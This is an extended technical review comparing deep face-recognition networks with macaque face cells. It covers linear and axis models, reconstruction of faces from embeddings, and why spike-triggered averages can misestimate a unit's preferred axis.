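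A quantitative test would start with the explained variance for each of the 50 numbers, on people absent from the training set. The natural baseline is the average face for each combination of head angle and lighting. A decoder must beat this baseline before we can conclude that it recovers anything about the person. Chang and Tsao's identification test, which checks whether a decoded vector is closest to the right face out of 40, would also work well if the other 39 faces had the same head angle and lighting as the target. Its score would be easier to interpret than a picture and would allow a rough comparison with the monkey data.

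### Reconstructing faces from embeddings

Security researchers have studied the same problem much more intensively. Recognition systems typically store embeddings instead of photographs, and a stolen embedding threatens privacy if someone can turn it back into a face. These studies do measure their results, usually by counting how often a recognition network accepts the reconstructed picture as the original person.

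Most recent methods use nonlinear maps. *GMoE-FTI* (Shen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) passes the embedding through fully connected layers with a variant of ReLU and uses the result to control StyleGAN3, a network that generates realistic faces. *CLIP-FTI* (Dai, Shen and colleagues, 2025) also uses a StyleGAN generator, but combines the embedding with information about features such as the eyes, nose and mouth, because earlier reconstructions had smoothed these over. *FastAvatar* (2025) uses a small nonlinear network to turn the output of a face-recognition network into a code for a three-dimensional head.

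Han, Li and Denzler (2026), in *Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models*, tested two nonlinear maps that convert one recognition network's embeddings into those a ready-made face generator expects. The first map is a conventional three-layer network, and the second also learns the shape of the nonlinear functions it applies. For embeddings from the network IRSE50, four other recognition networks accepted an average of 81.5 percent of the reconstructions made with the first map and 83.7 percent with the second, compared with 7.5 percent without conversion. They did not test a linear map, so these figures cannot show that the nonlinearity was necessary.

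A linear map can be enough to reconstruct recognizable faces from a network's embeddings. In *Face Reconstruction from Face Embeddings using Adapter to a Face Foundation Model*, Otroshi Shahreza, George and Marcel (2024) used a single linear layer of 512 × 512 weights to convert embeddings into inputs for Arc2Face, a generator trained on 42 million face images. They set each recognition network's threshold so that it accepted only one in a thousand pairs of different people as a match. On LFW, ArcFace accepted 95.7 percent of the reconstructions made from its own embeddings as matches to the original person. The lowest rate among the six networks tested was 67.1 percent, for RepVGG.

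These rates depend on more than likeness. At the same threshold, RepVGG matched only 58.1 percent of pairs of real LFW photographs of the same person, a lower rate than for reconstructions. This is probably because the network compared each reconstruction with the embedding it was made from, whereas two photographs of a person differ in expression, angle and lighting. When Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues gave the reconstructions from ArcFace embeddings to the five other networks, those networks accepted between 52.5 and 92.4 percent of them.

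Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *Inverting Black-Box Face Recognition Systems via Zero-Order Optimization in Eigenface Space*, show more clearly why a second network should do the scoring, since a reconstruction can score well on the network that guided it but worse on another. Their reconstructions are weighted sums of eigenfaces, so the image model is linear, but they find the weights by a repeated search guided by similarity scores rather than by fitting a map from embeddings. They replaced one photograph in each matching LFW pair with a reconstruction guided by ArcFace's scores. ArcFace's verification accuracy was 99.83 percent with real photographs and 99.78 percent with the reconstructions, while FaceNet's fell from 99.18 percent to 92.23 percent.

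### What the linear step establishes

In the Arc2Face experiment, a linear map converts one recognition network's embedding into another's, and a highly nonlinear generator then turns the converted embedding into a picture. The result therefore supports a linear relation between the embeddings of different networks, which other studies have measured directly, but not a linear relation between an embedding and a face vector.

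McNeely-White, Sattelberg and colleagues (2021), in *Canonical Face Embeddings*, compared ten convolutional networks for face verification. At a threshold that let through 1 percent of false matches, the networks accepted an average of 96 percent of true matches when both embeddings in a pair came from the same network. The average was 95 percent when one embedding came from another network and a linear map converted it, and 91 percent when the map could only rotate the embedding.

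Rubab and colleagues fitted linear maps between the embeddings of different networks, using 70 percent of the people in a dataset, and tested the maps on the rest. On LFW, with a linear map from ArcFace to AdaFace, the right person ranked first 99.6 percent of the time, compared with 0.2 percent without a map. The two networks arrange faces in nearly the same way but use different coordinates. This helps explain why a reconstruction method trained on ArcFace embeddings draws the wrong person when given AdaFace embeddings, a failure that Shen and colleagues set out to fix.

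Rubab and colleagues suggest that face embeddings lie on a curved surface, and that an ordinary collection of faces covers a region small enough to be nearly flat. This would explain why their quadratic maps and small neural networks did little better than their linear maps. The same explanation might apply to maps between embeddings and face vectors, but not necessarily, because two networks that share a nonlinear response to shape and appearance can still be linearly related to each other. A direct test would be to repeat the comparison of linear, quadratic and neural-network maps with the 50 AAM numbers as the target.

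Reconstruction failures give some idea of which numbers would be hard to decode. Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues found that their reconstructions often had the wrong age, reproduced extreme expressions and head angles poorly, and sometimes changed the person's apparent ethnicity. They suggest that embeddings may lack enough detail about some attributes. The generator may also be partly responsible, at least for the errors in head angle, because Parde and colleagues recovered head angle from an embedding with a linear regression.

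### Recognising people from predicted responses

Dong and colleagues also tested the encoding model by using its predicted responses, T**f** + **b**, for recognition. They reasoned that good substitutes for the real responses should support recognition about as well.

They first measured how often VGG-Face identified the right person among the 249 in Multi-PIE, using rendered faces and the same five splits as for encoding. Random guessing would be right 0.4 percent of the time.

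| Split | What was new in the test images | Only the classification layer retrained | All layers retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Three head angles | 72.70% | 83.73% |
| 2 | Two head angles | 75.74% | 88.05% |
| 3 | Lighting | 99.54% | 99.01% |
| 4 | Four head angles | 58.78% | 72.33% |
| 5 | Four head angles, chosen at random for each person | 61.71% | 81.90% |

Changes in lighting caused hardly any errors, but unfamiliar head angles caused many. Dong and colleagues then trained linear classifiers on the predicted responses, using two standard training objectives. Classifiers based on layers 14 and 15 did about as well as VGG-Face or better, and those based on layer 13 came close in most cases.

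At first sight this is remarkable, because the predicted responses for layer 15 had an average correlation of only about 0.4 with the real ones. But a linear classifier can succeed here whether or not the predictions are accurate. Such a classifier gives each person *j* a score, **θ**ⱼ·**r**, and chooses the person with the highest score. Applied to predicted responses, the score is

**θ**ⱼ·(T**f** + **b**) = (Tᵀ**θ**ⱼ)·**f** + **θ**ⱼ·**b**.

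The right-hand side is a weighted sum of the 50 numbers in the face vector plus a constant, so a linear classifier on the predicted responses is also a linear classifier on the face vector.

The reverse also holds for almost any T. Suppose that the best classifier on the face vector gives person *j* the weights **φ**ⱼ. If T has rank 50, meaning that none of its columns is a combination of the others, the choice

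**θ**ⱼ = T(TᵀT)⁻¹**φ**ⱼ

produces exactly those weights. The constants can match too, unless **b** happens to be a combination of T's columns. The same classifiers are then available whether T comes from VGG-Face, from an untrained network or from a table of random numbers.

Regularization gives T some influence. Dong and colleagues' training objectives penalise the squared length of **θ**ⱼ, and ignoring the constants, the smallest penalty for a given set of weights on the face vector is

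**φ**ⱼᵀ(TᵀT)⁻¹**φ**ⱼ.

The classifier therefore incurs a smaller penalty for using directions of face space that T stretches. If those directions distinguish people, the penalty makes the classifier rely on them more. This effect is probably small when the penalty is light and there are plenty of training images.

The recognition scores are thus mainly evidence about the face vectors. They suggest that 50 AAM numbers and a linear classifier are enough to tell 249 known people apart about as well as VGG-Face can from the rendered images, which contain no additional information. A simple control would be to train the same classifiers directly on the face vectors, and again on predictions from a random T. If the accuracies stayed the same, the test would not support the encoding model.

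It is more surprising that VGG-Face did not do better at unfamiliar head angles, since its training should have made its responses tolerant of them. One possible reason is that it was trained on photographs, so rendered faces without hair or background are unusual inputs. It improved on all four head-angle splits after Dong and colleagues retrained every layer, which is consistent with this explanation.

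### Verification by distance

Verification is a better test of the encoding model because it has no trained classifier that could compensate for a poor T. Dong and colleagues compared two faces by the distance between their predicted responses. The constants cancel, and the squared distance is

|T**f**₁ − T**f**₂|² = (**f**₁ − **f**₂)ᵀTᵀT(**f**₁ − **f**₂).

The matrix TᵀT determines how much each direction in face space contributes to the distance between two faces after T is applied. Suppose the face vector has two entries, eye spacing and lighting direction. Two photographs of one person differ by 0 in eye spacing and 2 in lighting. Photographs of two different people in the same light differ by 1 in eye spacing and 0 in lighting. The distance between face vectors is 2 for the same person and 1 for different people, so no threshold can accept the first pair as a match and reject the second.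 If T multiplies eye spacing by 3 and lighting by 0.5, the distances become 1 and 3, and a threshold of 2 classifies both pairs correctly.

Dong and colleagues tested all six networks this way on the LFW and MegaFace pairs. They measured accuracy, with a threshold chosen on the training data, and the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where false acceptances and false rejections are equally common. On both measures, the predicted responses performed close to the real ones. They also mention similar results, without giving figures, for finding another picture of the same person in a set of faces.

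This result could mean that the linear part of each network's code emphasises the differences that matter for identity. Establishing that requires a comparison with verification by the distance between the face vectors themselves, a baseline that Dong and colleagues do not report. If the face vectors did almost as well on their own, T would add little. If they did much worse, the fitted weights would have captured something that the networks learned about which differences to ignore. In that case, a random T with hundreds of rows would also do much worse than the fitted one, because it would roughly preserve the distances between face vectors.

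A fair baseline should also include a version in which each of the 50 numbers has the same variance. The first few components, which may largely reflect head angle, dominate the distance between raw face vectors, so rescaling them could improve verification without a network.

Even without these baselines, the comparison with the real responses suggests that the residue adds little to verifying these rendered faces by distance. The predicted responses leave out the residue, which is most of the variance in a typical unit, yet verification barely changed. The residue may still contain identity information that duplicates the linear part, and it could matter more for photographs, which contain details that 50 numbers leave out.

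## Testing the axis model on network units

A linear model of a unit is also an axis model, so the axis model should predict network units at least as well as the linear model. Chang and Tsao found that the axis model fits the units of a small network well, but Dong and colleagues found that it fails in six larger networks. The two teams estimated the preferred axis differently, which may explain most of the disagreement.

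### A small network with one unit per person

The small face-identification network in *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain* has two convolutional layers with pooling, followed by fully connected layers of 200 and 500 units. Each unit in the final layer gives the score for one person.

Chang and Tsao showed the trained network the 2,000 frontal faces from the monkey experiments and fitted the axis and exemplar models to the final-layer units in the same way as to the face cells. On average, the axis model explained 80.0 percent of the variance in the units' responses, compared with 67.5 percent for the exemplar model.

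Chang and Tsao found this surprising. Each unit's task was to pick out one person, so they might have expected it to respond most to that person and less to faces farther away in any direction. The task does not require this. Suppose a unit's score were minus the squared distance between the viewed face **f** and its own person's face. Training converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which depends only on the differences between scores. The only nonlinear part of the squared distance, |**f**|², is the same for every unit, so it cancels in these differences, as it does with exemplar cells. A unit with an axis pointing towards its person can therefore do the same job as a unit that measures distance.

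The training images also made this result more likely. Chang and Tsao trained the network on AAM-rendered faces, so the people differed only in their AAM coordinates. They point out that they gave the network no information about the axes of face space, but it had to recover something related to those coordinates to separate the people while ignoring view and position. Networks trained on photographs can use much more information, including hair and fine skin texture, and might rely less on the AAM's 50 coordinates.

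The units were also tuned more to appearance than to shape, like cells in the face patch AM. Chang and Tsao suggest that an axis code may arise naturally from the demands of efficient face recognition. One small network is limited evidence for that, but it shows that training on identity alone can produce units that an axis model fits well.

### The 2019 test

Dong and colleagues tested the axis model on the same networks, rendered faces and data splits as the linear model. For each unit, they computed the spike-triggered average (STA) over the training images and then fitted a cubic curve to the projection of each face onto it. They adjusted only the curve's four coefficients to improve the predictions and kept the axis fixed at the STA.

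On Multi-PIE, the average correlation between the axis model's predicted responses and the actual responses was below 0.25 in most cases for all three layers of VGG-Face. On LFW and MegaFace, it was close to 0.25 in most cases for all six networks. The linear model had reached 0.4 to 0.6 in most of these tests. Faces reconstructed with the axis model looked very different from the originals, and its predicted responses worked less well for verification than the real ones. Linear classifiers trained on the predictions were also much less accurate than VGG-Face in most cases. They did best when the test images differed from the training images only in lighting.

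Dong and colleagues tested a more restricted model than the one that had succeeded in cells. They used the STA as the axis, a natural reading of the monkey study because Chang and Tsao describe face cells as projecting faces onto the "STA" axis. But Chang and Tsao fitted the weights directly when they measured how well the axis model predicts responses.

### Why the STA can miss the axis of a linear unit

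The explanation that follows is a derivation from the two teams' published methods, and not something that either team measured.

Suppose that a unit is perfectly linear, with response *r* = **w**·**f** + *b*, and that the face vectors average to zero, as principal component scores normally do. Averaging over *n* faces gives

(1/*n*) Σ *r*ᵢ**f**ᵢ = (1/*n*) Σ **f**ᵢ(**f**ᵢ·**w**) = C**w** and (1/*n*) Σ *r*ᵢ = *b*,

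so the STA, which is the first average divided by the second, is

**a** = C**w**/*b*.

C is again the covariance matrix of the face vectors. The unit's true preferred axis is **w**, but the STA points along C**w**. These directions agree only in special cases, such as when all the dimensions are uncorrelated and have the same variance, or when the unit responds to a single dimension that is uncorrelated with the rest. Otherwise, the STA usually tilts towards the directions in which the faces vary most.

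The error can be large. Suppose that a face space has two uncorrelated dimensions: head angle *x*, with a variance of 100, and eye spacing *y*, with a variance of 1. A unit responds with

*r* = 0.2*x* + 10*y* + 50.

Head angle contributes 0.2² × 100 = 4 to the variance of the response and eye spacing contributes 10² × 1 = 100, so head angle barely affects this unit's response, as it should in a good recognition network. To get the STA, we multiply each weight by the variance of its feature and divide by the average response of 50. This gives (0.4, 0.2), with twice as much weight on head angle as on eye spacing.

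Four faces are enough to reproduce these variances. The last column gives the projection after dividing head angle by 10, so that both dimensions have a variance of 1.

| Face (*x*, *y*) | Response | Projection onto the STA | Projection after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 1) | 62 | 4.2 | 0.24 |
| (10, −1) | 42 | 3.8 | −0.16 |
| (−10, 1) | 58 | −3.8 | 0.16 |
| (−10, −1) | 38 | −4.2 | −0.24 |

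The second and third faces show the problem. The unit responds much more to the third, but the second has a much higher projection onto the STA. The covariance between the response and the projection is 10, and their variances are 104 and 16.04, so the correlation is

10 / √(104 × 16.04) = 0.24.

The projection explains 6 percent of the variance in the response of a perfectly linear unit, a correlation of 0.24. Fitting a cubic curve to thousands of faces would not improve this if both dimensions were normally distributed, because the best prediction of the response from the projection would then be a straight line. A cubic curve could fit the data exactly if there were only four points.

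Rescaling head angle solves the problem. If *x*′ = *x*/10, the same unit's response is 2*x*′ + 10*y* + 50. The STA is now (0.04, 0.2), which is proportional to the true weights (2, 10), and the correlation is 1. Only the scale for head angle has changed, not the faces or the unit.

If the dimensions are correlated, rescaling each one separately is not enough. Multiplying the STA by the inverse of the covariance matrix works whether or not they are correlated, since C⁻¹C**w** = **w**. Dong and colleagues probably needed this full correction because they ran PCA on shape and appearance separately, so shape dimensions could still correlate with appearance dimensions, for example when turning the head changes both.

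This bias is well known in research on other sensory neurons. Lesica, Ishii and colleagues simulated a neuron that takes a weighted sum of two successive brightness values and replaces negative totals with zero, as a ReLU does (*Estimating Receptive Fields from Responses to Natural Stimuli with Asymmetric Intensity Distributions*, 2008). When the successive values were correlated, the spike-triggered average tilted towards the direction in which they varied most. Correcting for the covariance recovered the true weights.

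The correction does not remove every error in the estimate. When Lesica and colleagues drew the brightness values from a skewed distribution, the estimate stayed wrong even though the values were uncorrelated, because the neuron's threshold interacted with the shape of the distribution. The correction also divides by the variance along each principal component, which amplifies noise where the variance is small. This is a concern for a noisy cell tested with a few thousand faces, but less of a concern for a network unit, which gives the same response to the same image every time.

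In *Models of Neuronal Stimulus-Response Functions*, Meyer, Williamson and colleagues (2017) distinguish a model, which specifies how responses depend on stimuli, from the method used to estimate its parameters. They note that least squares gives an unbiased estimate of a linear neuron's weights whatever the distribution of the stimuli, whereas the STA requires a symmetric distribution. The 2019 result may therefore be evidence against a method of estimating the axis rather than against the axis model. More recent studies of face cells, such as those by She and colleagues and Shi and colleagues, avoid the problem by using regression weights to define the preferred axis.

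### Could this account for the low correlations?

The two-dimensional example uses invented variances, so its match with the reported value of 0.25 is a coincidence. A better estimate needs a formula for any number of dimensions. If the dimensions are uncorrelated, the correlation between a linear unit's response and its projection onto the STA is

ρ = 1/√(1 + *V*²).

Here *V* is the standard deviation of the dimensions' variances divided by their mean, with each dimension weighted by its share of the variance in the unit's response. If all the variances are equal, *V* is 0 and ρ is 1. In the two-dimensional example, *V* is about 4.

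Real units are not perfectly linear. If the best linear prediction has a correlation of *R* with a unit's response, the projection onto the STA has a correlation of *R*ρ with that response, because the least-squares residual is uncorrelated with every direction in face space. In the networks where *R* was about 0.6, a correlation of 0.25 requires a ρ of about 0.42.

Dong and colleagues do not report the variances of their 50 numbers or mention rescaling them. Chang and Tsao gave shape and appearance the same total variance. Without that step, the thousands of pixel values in the appearance part could easily have a far larger total variance than the 136 landmark coordinates in the shape part.

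The table shows the values expected under two simple assumptions. The first is that the variance of the *k*th component within each group of 25 components is proportional to 1/*k*, a plausible rate of decline for principal components. The second is that all 50 components contribute equally to the linear part of the unit's response.

| Scaling of the face vector | ρ | Expected correlation if *R* = 0.6 |
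|---|---|---|
| All 50 variances equal | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Variances decline within each group, equal totals for shape and appearance | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Variances decline within each group, one group's total far larger | 0.43 | 0.26 |

Unequal variances could therefore produce the whole drop from 0.6 to about 0.25 without extreme assumptions. The true figure could be higher or lower, depending on which components drive the units. If a network learns to ignore head angle and lighting, as in the two-dimensional example, the high-variance components will contribute less to the responses and the STA may be even less accurate.

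Dong and colleagues provide stronger evidence. They applied a cubic curve to the full linear model's predictions, and the results did not change. That procedure is itself an axis model, with weights from least squares instead of the STA. It differs from Chang and Tsao's version only in fitting the weights before the curve instead of at the same time. Fitting them together can only improve the fit to the training images, and with so many images it is unlikely to make predictions for new ones much worse. By this reasoning, Chang and Tsao's version would also have reached about 0.6 in the four newer networks.

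Dong and colleagues say instead that the linear model probably did better because it has many more fitted parameters, 51 for each unit compared with four in their version of the axis model. They are right that fixing the axis removes most of the model's freedom. But the number of parameters cannot be the whole explanation, because rescaling head angle in the two-dimensional example raises the correlation from 0.24 to 1 without adding any. The explanation also would not apply to Chang and Tsao's version, which has 54 parameters, slightly more than the linear model.

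### Poor reconstructions from good units

A biased axis would also make decoding inaccurate. Suppose a second unit responds with 0.2*x* − 10*y* + 50. Half the sum of the two responses is 0.2*x* + 50 and half the difference is 10*y*, so the two responses determine head angle and eye spacing exactly.

Now suppose that a decoder uses the STAs instead of the true weights. The best straight-line fit to each unit's projection gives the predictions

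*r*₁ = 0.25*x* + 0.125*y* + 50 and *r*₂ = 0.25*x* − 0.125*y* + 50.

Solving these equations for the face gives about 0.8 times the true head angle and 80 times the true deviation in eye spacing. A face with slightly wide-set eyes would be severely distorted, even though both units are perfectly linear. Dong and colleagues do not describe their axis-model decoder in detail, so this calculation shows only that a decoder can reconstruct faces poorly from linear units.

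Verification would suffer for a similar reason. With the real responses, a typical difference in eye spacing contributes 25 times as much to the squared distance between two faces as a typical difference in head angle. With the responses predicted from the STAs, head angle contributes 400 times as much as eye spacing, so two photographs of one person from different angles would look like different people.

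The classifiers are harder to explain this way. If the curves were straight lines, a linear classifier could in principle undo the distortion by giving very large weights to the small differences in eye spacing. But the training objectives penalise large weights, and the cubic curves also complicate the task. These two obstacles probably explain why the classifiers did best when the training images included every head angle in the test. That result also suggests that the penalty had an effect, so the linear model's success in recognition may depend somewhat more on its fitted weights than the algebra of unpenalised classifiers implies.

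### Has anyone repeated the test?

No one appears to have published a rerun of the 2019 test with a fitted axis or a corrected STA. The closest work is by Raman and Hosoya (2020), in *Convolutional neural networks explain tuning properties of anterior, but not middle, face-processing*. They trained a seven-layer network on photographs of 2,622 people, then showed it 2,000 frontal AAM faces. They drew the 50 numbers for each face from a distribution with the same variance in every dimension, so the STA of a linear unit would point along its true axis.

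Raman and Hosoya kept only units that responded at least twice as strongly to faces as to objects. These units had ramp-shaped tuning along the STA and flat tuning at right angles to it, as Chang and Tsao had found in face cells. The index of shape preference, which is positive for shape and negative for appearance, fell from an average of 0.12 in the first layer to −0.27 in the seventh. The averages for the monkey cells were 0.29 in the middle patches and −0.19 in AM. The average correlation between the STAs for frontal and profile faces rose from 0.08 in the first layer to 0.22 in the seventh, compared with 0.31 in AM.

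Raman and Hosoya obtained broadly similar results on shape preference and view tolerance with VGG-Face, one of the networks in the 2019 study. This makes it more likely that the STA is informative about such units when the face vectors are suitably scaled. But they do not report how much of the units' responses the axis predicts.

The ramp-and-flat pattern also appeared in the lower layers, where units detect simple local features, so even simple units can produce it. Raman and Hosoya suggest that the weak nonlinearity of these layers may partly explain this, and that such units may be classed as face-selective only because of the particular images used in the test.

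Tuning can be flat at right angles to the STA even when the STA is the wrong axis. In the two-dimensional example, the direction at right angles to the STA is (1, −2). Its covariance with the response is 0.2 × 100 − 2 × 10 = 0, so with bell-shaped distributions the average tuning curve along it is flat. A test with evenly spaced faces would reveal the error, because the response would change almost twice as steeply along this direction as along the STA. Chang and Tsao's test of this kind found almost no such change in AM cells, so the bias in those cells was probably small, at least in the direction they tested.

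Wang, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *Face identity coding in the deep neural network and primate brain*, studied VGG-Face with 500 photographs of 50 celebrities. They placed the photographs on a two-dimensional map, with faces close together if they evoked similar responses in a layer. Some units responded strongly to several people. For 24.9 percent of these units in layer 14 and 36.5 percent in layer 15, those people were neighbours on the map. Wang and colleagues call this region-based coding.

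Such a region is compatible with the axis model, because a unit that responds only beyond some point on its axis would also prefer a group of similar faces. The map is a nonlinear summary of the layer's responses, so a straight axis in AAM space could take almost any shape on it. We therefore cannot tell from these results whether the units have preferred axes in the AAM's coordinates.

### Units and cells side by side

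The scores from the two studies look very different, but the conditions do too. The percentages for the 2019 networks are the squares of the average correlations.

| Test | Faces | How the axis was estimated | Score on new faces | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macaque face cells | Random AAM faces, all frontal | Weights and cubic curve fitted together | 56.9% of variance | 71.1% |
| Small network, final layer | Same as for the cells | Same as for the cells | 80.0% of variance | None reported; 100% without added noise |
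| 2019 networks, linear model | AAM versions of photographs, with varied head angle and lighting | Least squares, no curve | Correlation mostly 0.4 to 0.6 (16% to 36%) | 100% |
| 2019 networks, axis model | Same as for the linear model | STA, then a cubic curve | Correlation about 0.25 or less (6%) | 100% |

Chang and Tsao used the same faces and models for the cells and the small network, so the two can be compared. The axis model explained 80 percent of the predictable variance in the cells and 80 percent of the total variance in the units. The match is partly luck, since the figure for the cells depends on an estimate of their noise, but it suggests that the axis model fails to explain a similar share of the response in both. Its advantage over the exemplar model was larger in the cells (21 percent of the predictable variance) than in the units (12.5 percent).

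The two tests on the 2019 networks used the same units and images, so their results can also be compared with each other. The difference between them shows how much fixing the axis at the STA worsens the fit.

Comparisons between the two studies are much less informative. Besides the differences in head angle and lighting, the 2019 networks had learned from photographs instead of AAM faces, and most of the units were in the layer below the one that produces the classification scores. Any of these differences could contribute to the gap between 80 and 36 percent.

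Dong and colleagues conclude that networks and IT cortex are similar at a "coarse-grained" level, because a linear model works in both, but differ at a "finer-grained" level, because the axis model works only in cortex. The evidence for the finer difference is weak because it depends on comparing an axis fitted to the cells' responses with an uncorrected STA in the networks. Also, the linear model that succeeded in the networks is itself an axis model.

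The coarse similarity is better supported, but it is a modest claim. Both the networks and the monkey face cells show a linear trend in AAM coordinates and allow some linear decoding. Wang and colleagues found another kind of similarity by showing the same 500 photographs to VGG-Face and a monkey. From the network's intermediate layers onwards, the more the responses to two people differed in the network, the more they tended to differ in the monkey's IT cortex. This match weakened in the last layers, where Dong and colleagues looked for a code like that of IT cortex.

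Network units and face cells may still differ in finer ways. The small network's units predicted the responses of face cells much less accurately than the AAM did, and Raman and Hosoya found no single layer that matched the middle face patches on every property they tested. But these differences concern which features of a face drive the responses, and a unit and a cell can differ in that way even if each has a single preferred axis.

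## What a linear fit misses in face-recognition networks

Even in the best-fitting networks that Dong and colleagues tested, a linear fit to the face vector left nearly two thirds of a typical unit's variance unexplained. For the rendered faces in those tests, all of the unexplained variance comes from nonlinear responses to the vector's 50 numbers. The fit explains even less of the variance for photographs, which also contain details that the face vector does not describe.

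### Head angle

Suppose a unit's response is the square of the head angle, so equal turns to the left and right produce the same response. Measured in units of 15 degrees, the seven angles in Multi-PIE run from −3 to 3, and the responses are 9, 4, 1, 0, 1, 4 and 9. The products of angle and response on the left cancel those on the right, so the correlation between angle and response is zero. The best-fitting straight line is therefore flat, even though the angle completely determines the response.

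A linear fit can do worse when the training angles are chosen unevenly. In the first of Dong and colleagues' Multi-PIE splits, the training angles are −2, −1, 0 and 3 on this scale, and the best line through the responses slopes upwards. At the test angles of −3, 1 and 2, the line predicts −0.4, 4.8 and 6.1, but the unit's responses are 9, 1 and 4. The correlation between prediction and response is −0.84.

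But a face vector contains more than the angle. A turned face looks narrower whichever way it turns, and up to 45 degrees this narrowing is almost proportional to the squared angle. A linear model can put weight on the narrowing, so it might fit this unit well.

Features that stick out from the face are harder to recover with a linear fit. If someone's nose is 2 millimetres longer than average, its tip appears 1 millimetre farther right than the tip of an average nose when the head turns 30 degrees to the right, and 1 millimetre farther left when the head turns 30 degrees to the left. A unit that tracked nose length from any view would respond identically to both turns, even though the tip shifts in opposite directions. Over equal numbers of left and right turns, nose length has no linear relation to the position of the tip. Recovering nose length requires multiplying that position by the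 direction of the turn, which a weighted sum cannot do.

A linear model captures widths much better. Leaving aside the alignment of the landmarks, it could explain about 98 percent of the variance in a unit that tracked the true distance between the eyes across the seven angles. A linear model may therefore fit some features well and others badly in a network that recognises people from any view.

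### How mirror-symmetric tuning arises

A unit has mirror-symmetric tuning, as cells in the face patch AL do, if it responds differently to different views but similarly to mirror-image views. Farzmahdi and colleagues looked for this tuning by showing networks three-dimensional models of faces and other objects from nine angles, ranging from one profile to the other. For each layer, they tabulated how much the responses differed between every pair of views, then correlated the table with its mirror image. The correlation is close to 1 if the layer's responses distinguish views but not left from right, and close to 0 if they don't depend on the view.

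In AlexNet, a network trained to classify objects, this index for faces was below 0.1 in the convolutional layers and above 0.6 from the first fully connected layer onwards. It also peaked in the fully connected or pooling layers of several other convolutional networks, including VGG-Face. A vision transformer did not show this pattern.

Farzmahdi and colleagues explain the jump in two steps. Training on symmetric objects makes the convolutional layers respond to a mirrored image with a mirrored map of activity. The next layer then combines activity from across the whole map, so its response no longer depends on which side the activity was on. When they replaced AlexNet's first fully connected layer with a plain average over each map, the index hardly changed, so the tuning does not depend on a special pattern of weights in that layer.

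The researchers tested the first step by training the same network design on four sets of images. The network trained on photographs of animals and vehicles developed mirror-symmetric tuning to faces, although the set contained no human faces. The one trained on photographs of house numbers, which are mostly asymmetric, developed very little. The tuning returned when the researchers added mirrored digits with the same labels as the originals, and disappeared when they labeled the mirrored digits as ten new classes. The last two networks saw identical images, so the difference came from whether the task required them to treat mirror images alike.

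This makes mirror-symmetric tuning likely in the fully connected layers of VGG-Face that Dong and colleagues tested. But the index does not measure how much of a unit's response depends on head angle, and Parde and colleagues found that very little of it does in a newer network. They grouped photographs into five levels of head turn, ignoring direction, so their analysis should have caught most of any mirror-symmetric tuning that was the same for all faces. Head angle accounted for 0.2 percent of the variance in the average unit and 1.8 percent in the most sensitive one. Their linear regression could also recover both the angle and direction of the turn, which would be impossible if every unit in the layer responded identically to left and right turns.

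VGG-Face is probably more sensitive to head angle, since it often misidentified people at unfamiliar angles in the 2019 tests. Multi-PIE also has equal numbers of faces at all seven angles, so angle has more influence than in a collection of mostly frontal photographs. Even so, a response to head angle that is the same for everyone seems unlikely to explain most of the gap.

Effects that differ from person to person could be larger. After a correction for chance, identity explains about 63 percent of the variance in the average unit of Parde and colleagues' network. The other 37 percent comes from differences between photographs of the same person. Head angle on its own explains almost none of that 37 percent, which leaves lighting, expression, image quality and effects of head angle that depend on the face.

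### Learning to ignore a feature

Leroy and colleagues measured whether changing one attribute of a photograph always moves its embedding in the same direction. They used a generator network to vary the head angle, age, hair colour, lighting and expression of 40 synthetic people, and ordinary image processing to vary brightness, hue and image quality. For pairs of nearby embeddings of the same person, they averaged

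1 − **v**·**v**′,

where **v** and **v**′ are the directions in which the two embeddings move when the attribute changes slightly, both scaled to length 1. The average, which they call the invariance energy, is 0 if every embedding moves the same way, as in a linear code, and about 1 if the directions are unrelated.

In FaceNet, ArcFace and AdaFace, the energy was highest for low-level properties such as contrast and lighting, and lowest for head angle and age. The low value for head angle is further evidence against a strongly mirror-symmetric code in these embeddings. Such a code would give a head turned left and the same head turned equally far right the same embedding. Turning both heads slightly to the right would then move their embeddings in opposite directions.

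Leroy and colleagues suggest that a network learns to ignore an attribute by folding its embedding space, much as crumpling a sheet of paper brings distant points together. They tested this by further training ArcFace and AdaFace on image sets in which only one attribute varied for each person. For every attribute, the energy was highest in the version trained to ignore it. This is good evidence that learning to ignore an attribute makes the network's response to it less linear.

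Lighting is therefore a plausible source of the nonlinearity in the 2019 tests, especially on Multi-PIE, where every person appeared under ten lighting conditions. But the energy depends only on the direction in which an embedding moves, not on how far it moves. If changes in lighting barely move the embedding, even a very irregular response would add little to the unexplained variance.

### Units that respond to several people

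A unit that responds strongly to a few people and weakly to everyone else looks like a counterexample to a linear account. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2021) found such units in VGG-Face, as they describe in *Face identity selectivity in the deep neural network and human brain*, an early version of their 2022 study. They first selected units that responded differently to different people, at a significance level of 0.01. They then counted a unit as selective for anyone whose photographs evoked a response at least two standard deviations above the average over all 50 people.

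A perfectly linear unit would often meet this criterion. If the 50 people's positions along its preferred axis follow a bell curve, each person has a 2.3 percent chance of lying more than two standard deviations above the mean, so on average 1.1 of them will. The table gives the chances for one such unit, assuming it passes the first test.

| People above the threshold | Chance | How the unit would be classed |
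|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | Not selective for anyone in particular |
| One | 37% | Selective for one person |
| Two or more | 32% | Selective for several people |

Finding both kinds of selective unit is therefore no evidence against a preferred axis. The units whose preferred people were neighbours on Wang and colleagues' map could, for example, have an axis that runs from male to female faces, since this difference formed one dimension of the map. The remaining units' preferred people were scattered, as we would also expect from many axis units.

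A better test would use faces that vary at right angles to the unit's fitted axis, as Chang and Tsao did with face cells.

In the network Parde and colleagues studied, more than half of the 512 units distinguished head angles to a statistically significant degree, but each did so very weakly. Accurate estimates of head angle required nearly half of the units, and estimates from 32 randomly chosen units were no better than chance. Anyone recording from one unit at a time would therefore wrongly conclude that the layer does not encode head angle.

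In a principal component analysis of the layer, information about identity lay mainly in the first 150 or so components, gender in roughly the next 50, and head angle in those after the 200th. The later components account for little of the variance, which is why the layer's units hardly seem to respond to head angle even though a decoder can recover it.

### What 50 numbers leave out

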